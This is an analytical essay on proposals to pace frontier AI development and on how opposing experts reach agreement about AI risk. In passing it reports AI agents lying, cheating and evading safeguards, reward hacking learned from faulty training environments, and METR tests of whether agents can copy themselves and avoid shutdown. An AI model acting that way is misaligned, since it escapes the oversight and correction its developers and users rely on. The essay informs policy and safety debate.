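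Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

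Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies divide words differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Mowshowitz therefore warned in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, although he found them useful for following one company's progress.

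### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve in return and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on loss misses what models learn after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

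OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz noticed that it shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the effect using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the most capable open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which is far from certain, two years under a perplexity limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it.

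Second, companies could evade the limit by training a model in a way that worsens its loss while barely affecting its usefulness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to some of the text it has to predict, so its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score, even if it can do almost everything else. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

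Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A model that gets rewards for exploiting a badly designed task may learn to exploit other things.

This last objection seems to apply to Anthropic's own six-week delay, which postpones only pretraining. The company could use the time for more reinforcement learning on existing models. Moving reinforcement learning staff to safety work reduces that risk, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

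Kaplan wanted developers to measure three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree less than the list of objections suggests. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, and according to Larsen and colleagues, he had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Both chief scientists think that developers should set limits they do not cross until safety improves and that perplexity is informative, though they differ on how much to rely on it.

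Larsen and colleagues, outsiders who favor a slowdown, would support the limit as Pachocki described it, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Their largest worry is that companies would continue to discover better training methods that the limit kept them from using. Progress could then jump if a company broke the limit or governments relaxed it. They would prefer to restrict research on such methods as well.

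Kaplan's article is better evidence of real agreement than the September endorsements. He explained which part of a rival's proposal he accepted and which part he thought would fail, and he used figures for the rival's own models to show why.

### Where the agreement ends

| Question | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What would developers measure? | Capability and risk, plus the time since a model finished training | Perplexity, among other things |
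| Where is the first limit? | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can improve others | No figure yet |
| Who would enforce it? | A government agency or testers it licenses | Nobody named |
| Why would it help? | Safety work would have time to catch up | AI would not outgrow human understanding and control |

Other leaders were vaguer. On the same day, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. That principle is compatible with both plans and favors neither.

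The last row of the table may matter most in the long run. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he wants to give them more time to do it. If he is right, companies could speed up again once the safety work succeeds. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, some limit would have to remain after alignment succeeded, until people could keep up. Both accounts support slowing down in 2027, but they could lead to opposite decisions once developers believe they have solved alignment.

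Amodei's account is easier to check than OpenAI's. If extra time makes models safer, the model Anthropic delayed should meet a higher standard than it would have in November, and the embedded evaluators could report whether it does. OpenAI's account concerns systems that do not exist yet, so for now people can test only the part about monitoring.

### What was binding in early December

No American law limited how fast a company could develop AI. State laws such as California's concerned transparency. VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

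Everything the companies had done was voluntary. OpenAI's September pause had ended. Anthropic's delay, its 14-day wait and its halt to new releases were still in effect, but Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The White House accord created no legal duties either.

The rest were only proposals: Amodei's law, the 60- to 90-day wait, OpenAI's limits on superintelligence, the perplexity threshold and Kaplan's additional measures. Control of Congress was due to change in January, when Anthropic also planned to resume pretraining. The company had promised to wait longer if its safety and security were still not good enough, and it would judge that itself.

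## Agreement reached by opponents who examined their dispute

Kaplan examined OpenAI's proposal before saying how far he agreed with it. Some opponents have gone further and studied their dispute together. If each side has tested the other's reasons, their remaining agreement may deserve more confidence than unexamined agreement.

### Choosing the evidence in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered a procedure of this kind, called adversarial collaboration. He was frustrated by debates in which each side cited only the evidence that suited it. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the opponents first identify exactly where they disagree and agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute. They then gather that evidence together and publish the results, whoever turns out to be right.

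People who have accepted a test as fair can't easily dismiss it after losing. Each side also has a motive to catch mistakes that favor the other, so those mistakes are less likely to survive. The procedure gives much less protection against mistakes that both sides make.

Scholars who try adversarial collaboration seldom abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One participant said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

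### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a version of this with AI in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute asked 22 people to estimate the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

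The institute chose participants because they disagreed. In an earlier tournament, each of the 11 skeptics had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The institute expected the 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers, to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. It began looking for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

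The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

Participants debated online. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The skeptics also had assigned reading on existential risk and question sessions with experts on it, so the study was a more thorough test of whether skeptics could be persuaded to worry than of whether worried participants could be persuaded to worry less.

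Neither group persuaded the other. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to governments' growing interest in AI safety, which they could have read about without joining the study.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The groups disagreed about which kinds of argument to trust. Skeptics thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely events, and distrusted theories that nobody had tested. The worried group thought survival would require such a chain, and that past rates of change are a poor guide to a technology without precedent.

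Good forecasting records come mostly from political events less than two years away, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to move people with good forecasting records. That would be persuasive if the records covered similar questions.

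Both groups agreed that by 2100 AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work (medians of 88 percent for the worried group and 90 percent for the skeptics). They also gave similar odds, 40 and 30 percent respectively, that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people miserable. But the worried group gave a 35 percent chance of such harm before 2100, while the skeptics gave 7.6 percent. People who agree about the long-run risk but not its timing could reasonably disagree about whether governments need to act this decade.

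One participant, a skeptic, thought policy shouldn't depend on whether the chance that AI kills 60 percent of humanity is 1 percent or 25 percent, writing that both figures are "too damn high". People can agree on a remedy even if their estimates of the danger are very different.

### What would change their minds

The organizers and participants proposed about 250 events that might narrow the gap, mostly by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

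The skeptics could not expect any event to move their estimates far. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Take two participants whom the study calls Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 percent and Blake at 0.2 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent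 and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their views on how likely the finding is gives about 22 percent, so the gap they should expect is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So the best question in the study would close about one point of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and estimate the reduction at about 5 percent.

But a question can help people agree on a policy even if it does little to settle their disagreement about the risk. The median skeptic put the chance of METR's finding at 1 percent, so a skeptic would seem to have little reason to oppose a rule that takes effect only after such a finding. METR used the same reasoning when it designed safety frameworks to appeal to people on both sides.

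For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent if three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median skeptic would ignore this, but would raise their estimate to 1 percent if superforecasters became much more worried. If members of a group rely so heavily on the same kind of people, an outsider shouldn't count the views of 11 members as 11 separate judgments.

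Most of the questions come due in 2030, but there is already some evidence on a few of them.

| Event by 2030 | Worried median | Skeptic median | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | METR found only part of this in early 2026 |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | Apparently yes, through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November |
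| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Unclear, since OpenAI paused its strongest models but may not have disabled any |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Not yet |

METR's evidence comes from its assessment of four developers in February and March. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue operations, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. That falls short of the third ability in the question. Newer models may come closer, and four years remain.

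The mathematics question shows that a dramatic event may matter little to either group's estimate of the risk. The skeptics thought an AI solution more likely than the worried group did. The median worried participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent after a solution and about 24 percent without one. The median skeptic would put it at 0.12 percent after a solution and 0.10 percent without one.

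### Two opposite forecasts and one list of policies

In April 2025 two groups published influential forecasts that seemed to have little in common. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In September Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

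That November the five of them and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides kept their long-term forecasts but listed where their expectations and policies for the next few years overlapped.

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Their agreement is more credible because they were looking for disagreement. However, Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others, who then revised it until it represented their views, so the agreement is a little less independent.

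| Policy that both sides back | Premise they share | How their reasons differ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on its own | AI is misaligned in ways that tests often miss | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions once developers have shown that AI is safe |
| Build controls that work even if alignment fails | The same | The *AI 2027* authors expect these controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman |
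| Invest in alignment research | Nobody has solved alignment | It is essential for one side and one useful tool among several for the other |
| Require transparency and regular independent audits, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | Outsiders need to know how developers keep AI safe | One side expects runaway progress, while the other values openness without it |
| Build technical expertise in government | Officials must understand AI to respond to it | Little difference |
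| Spread useful AI through the economy | People benefit from AI and learn its faults by using it | Little difference for the next few years |
| Watch for rapid progress in secret | Secrecy would prevent oversight | One side expects rapid progress, while the other expects obstacles but admits it could be wrong |

The agreement on critical systems comes close to agreement on the mechanism. Both sides think AI may have faults its developers haven't found, and that people can limit the damage by giving it less power. Anyone can check the first claim by looking for faults that the developers' tests missed.

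The two sides support alignment research for different reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen want it mainly because they think nothing else will control AI that is much smarter than people. Narayanan and Kapoor want it as one of several ways to manage ordinary products. Research that made today's chatbots more reliable but didn't work on superintelligence would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor but fail at what the others consider its main purpose.

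### When a policy is good under both forecasts

A policy that works whichever forecast is right has a real advantage, since governments don't have to settle the dispute before adopting it. Let p be the chance that progress is explosive, a the chance that the policy works if it is, and b the chance that the policy works if progress is gradual. The overall chance that it works is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

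Suppose, with invented figures, that audits have a 70 percent chance of working whether AI progress is explosive or gradual. Their overall chance of working is then 70 percent, whatever the probability of explosive progress. If another policy has a 90 percent chance of working under explosive progress and a 10 percent chance under gradual progress, its overall chance could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, and people who disagree about the probability of explosive progress will disagree about the policy.

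However, both 70 percent figures might depend on the assumption that auditors can recognize a dangerous model. If that assumption has a 60 percent chance of being true, and audits are useless when it is false, both figures fall to 42 percent (0.6 × 70). The authors' dispute gives them no particular reason to question this assumption, since they disagree about how fast AI will improve and both want audits.

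Openness could also speed up the race, which neither side intends. Both sides want information about AI capabilities and safety methods to reach the public quickly. But Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in November partly because the details could help other developers move faster. If Anthropic was right, some kinds of transparency would speed up the race under both forecasts.

The opponents disagree about the 2030s, but they may already have made the same mistake about what AI could do in 2026. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that prediction look too cautious, at least for mathematics.

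A list of shared policies also leaves out whatever only one side wants. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Larsen were among the six authors. They wanted more transparency, as they had in the joint essay, but also wanted to slow research and spread power across more companies and countries. Someone who read only the joint essay could have thought the more worried side considered the few shared measures sufficient.

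### Who chose the experts

Expert panels involve many more people than a joint essay, and governments often help choose their members. The largest panel on AI safety produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the first full edition, published in 2025, and more than 100 contributed to the second, published in February 2026.

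Governments chose the advisory panel but did not control the text. For the second edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one panel member. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The nominees ranged from university professors to Canada's chief science adviser, according to the British government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*. Panel members were also supposed to promote the findings at home.

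The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that the panel members gave only technical feedback and that neither they nor the report endorses any particular policy. Bommasani considers the report the best available summary of the evidence, but points out that its writers' main task was to gather evidence and note where scientists already agree, not to negotiate a new consensus.

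China, Britain and the European Union backed the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not. Support from both China and Western governments is modest evidence that the summary is fair, since each could have objected to a text that favored the other. This support is not evidence that they would accept the same rules, because backing the report did not oblige them to adopt any. The American refusal is weak evidence against the findings, since a government may decline to back an international report for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

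The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which came out of a conference hosted by Singapore, was about what scientists should study. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by the hosts, says it reflects priorities shared by over 100 experts from 11 countries. The participants, who included Chinese and Western researchers, agreed on three broad areas of work: assessing risks, building safe systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

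*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* builds on the International AI Safety Report, according to its abstract, so it was not an independent check on that report. Bengio also sat on the committee that wrote the consensus, alongside Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, according to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). Bengio, Tegmark and Russell had all supported the pause letter.

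### Committees that hide disagreement

A committee can reach agreement by dropping whatever its members dispute. The organizers in Singapore wanted research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable", according to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A list made that way will have broad support whether or not the committee understands the subject well. Agreement is stronger evidence when the list excludes more, and these three areas cover most of AI safety research. Agreement on them was useful for organizing cooperation between countries, but it is little help to an outsider choosing between methods.

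Members may also hide their differences to protect the committee's authority. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty studied a group of scientists who had to decide on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They were torn between presenting a united position, which would carry more authority, and reporting how much they disagreed. Officials who saw only the united position might have thought the dose limit more certain than the scientists did.

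The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, has its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they can't, Bommasani explains, they use standard terms tied to a scale of probabilities, so that "likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66 percent. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Recorded dissent can make the remaining agreement more credible, although readers may ignore the dissent, as happened with the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

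Standard terms such as "likely" prevent a committee from passing off a guess as a certainty, but they don't show how its members are divided. Suppose half the members think a claim has a 95 percent chance of being true and the other half think it has a 45 percent chance. The average is 70 percent, so everyone might accept the word "likely", and a reader would not learn that half the committee thought the claim was probably false.

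The forecasting study avoided this problem by publishing the spread of estimates as well as the medians. The final estimates averaged about 12 percent, which describes neither group. A joint statement from the 22 participants calling the risk "about 12 percent" would have been less informative than their failure to agree.

The International AI Safety Report lies somewhere in between. Its first edition said that the contributors still disagreed on several questions about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. That is more honest than implying that they agreed, but an outsider deciding between policies would also want to know how many experts held each view and what evidence would change their minds.

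### Waiting for scientists to agree

These procedures all take time. Ajeya Cotra warned in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, that scientific agreement on AI risk may come too late. She compared science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is true. Strict rules of evidence prevent many mistakes but slow everyone down. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the IPCC published its first assessment 94 years later.

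AI can change faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers slightly. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, some programmers dropped out or switched to other tasks because they were unwilling to do their normal work without AI. The experiment no longer worked, and the old result described tools people had stopped using.

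Cotra does not conclude that governments should relax their standards of evidence. She thinks doing so would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI rules. She sees some hope because AI agents have already lied, cheated and evaded safeguards in thousands of public examples that scientists can study. AI itself might also help scientists reach agreement faster.

But more evidence may not be enough if people disagree about what it means. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. Opponents can find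 such differences before the evidence arrives, which may be the best reason to start examining their dispute early.

Even so, most of the study's questions do not come due until 2030. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo gave that year as his median forecast for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that such AI will exist before all the questions are resolved.
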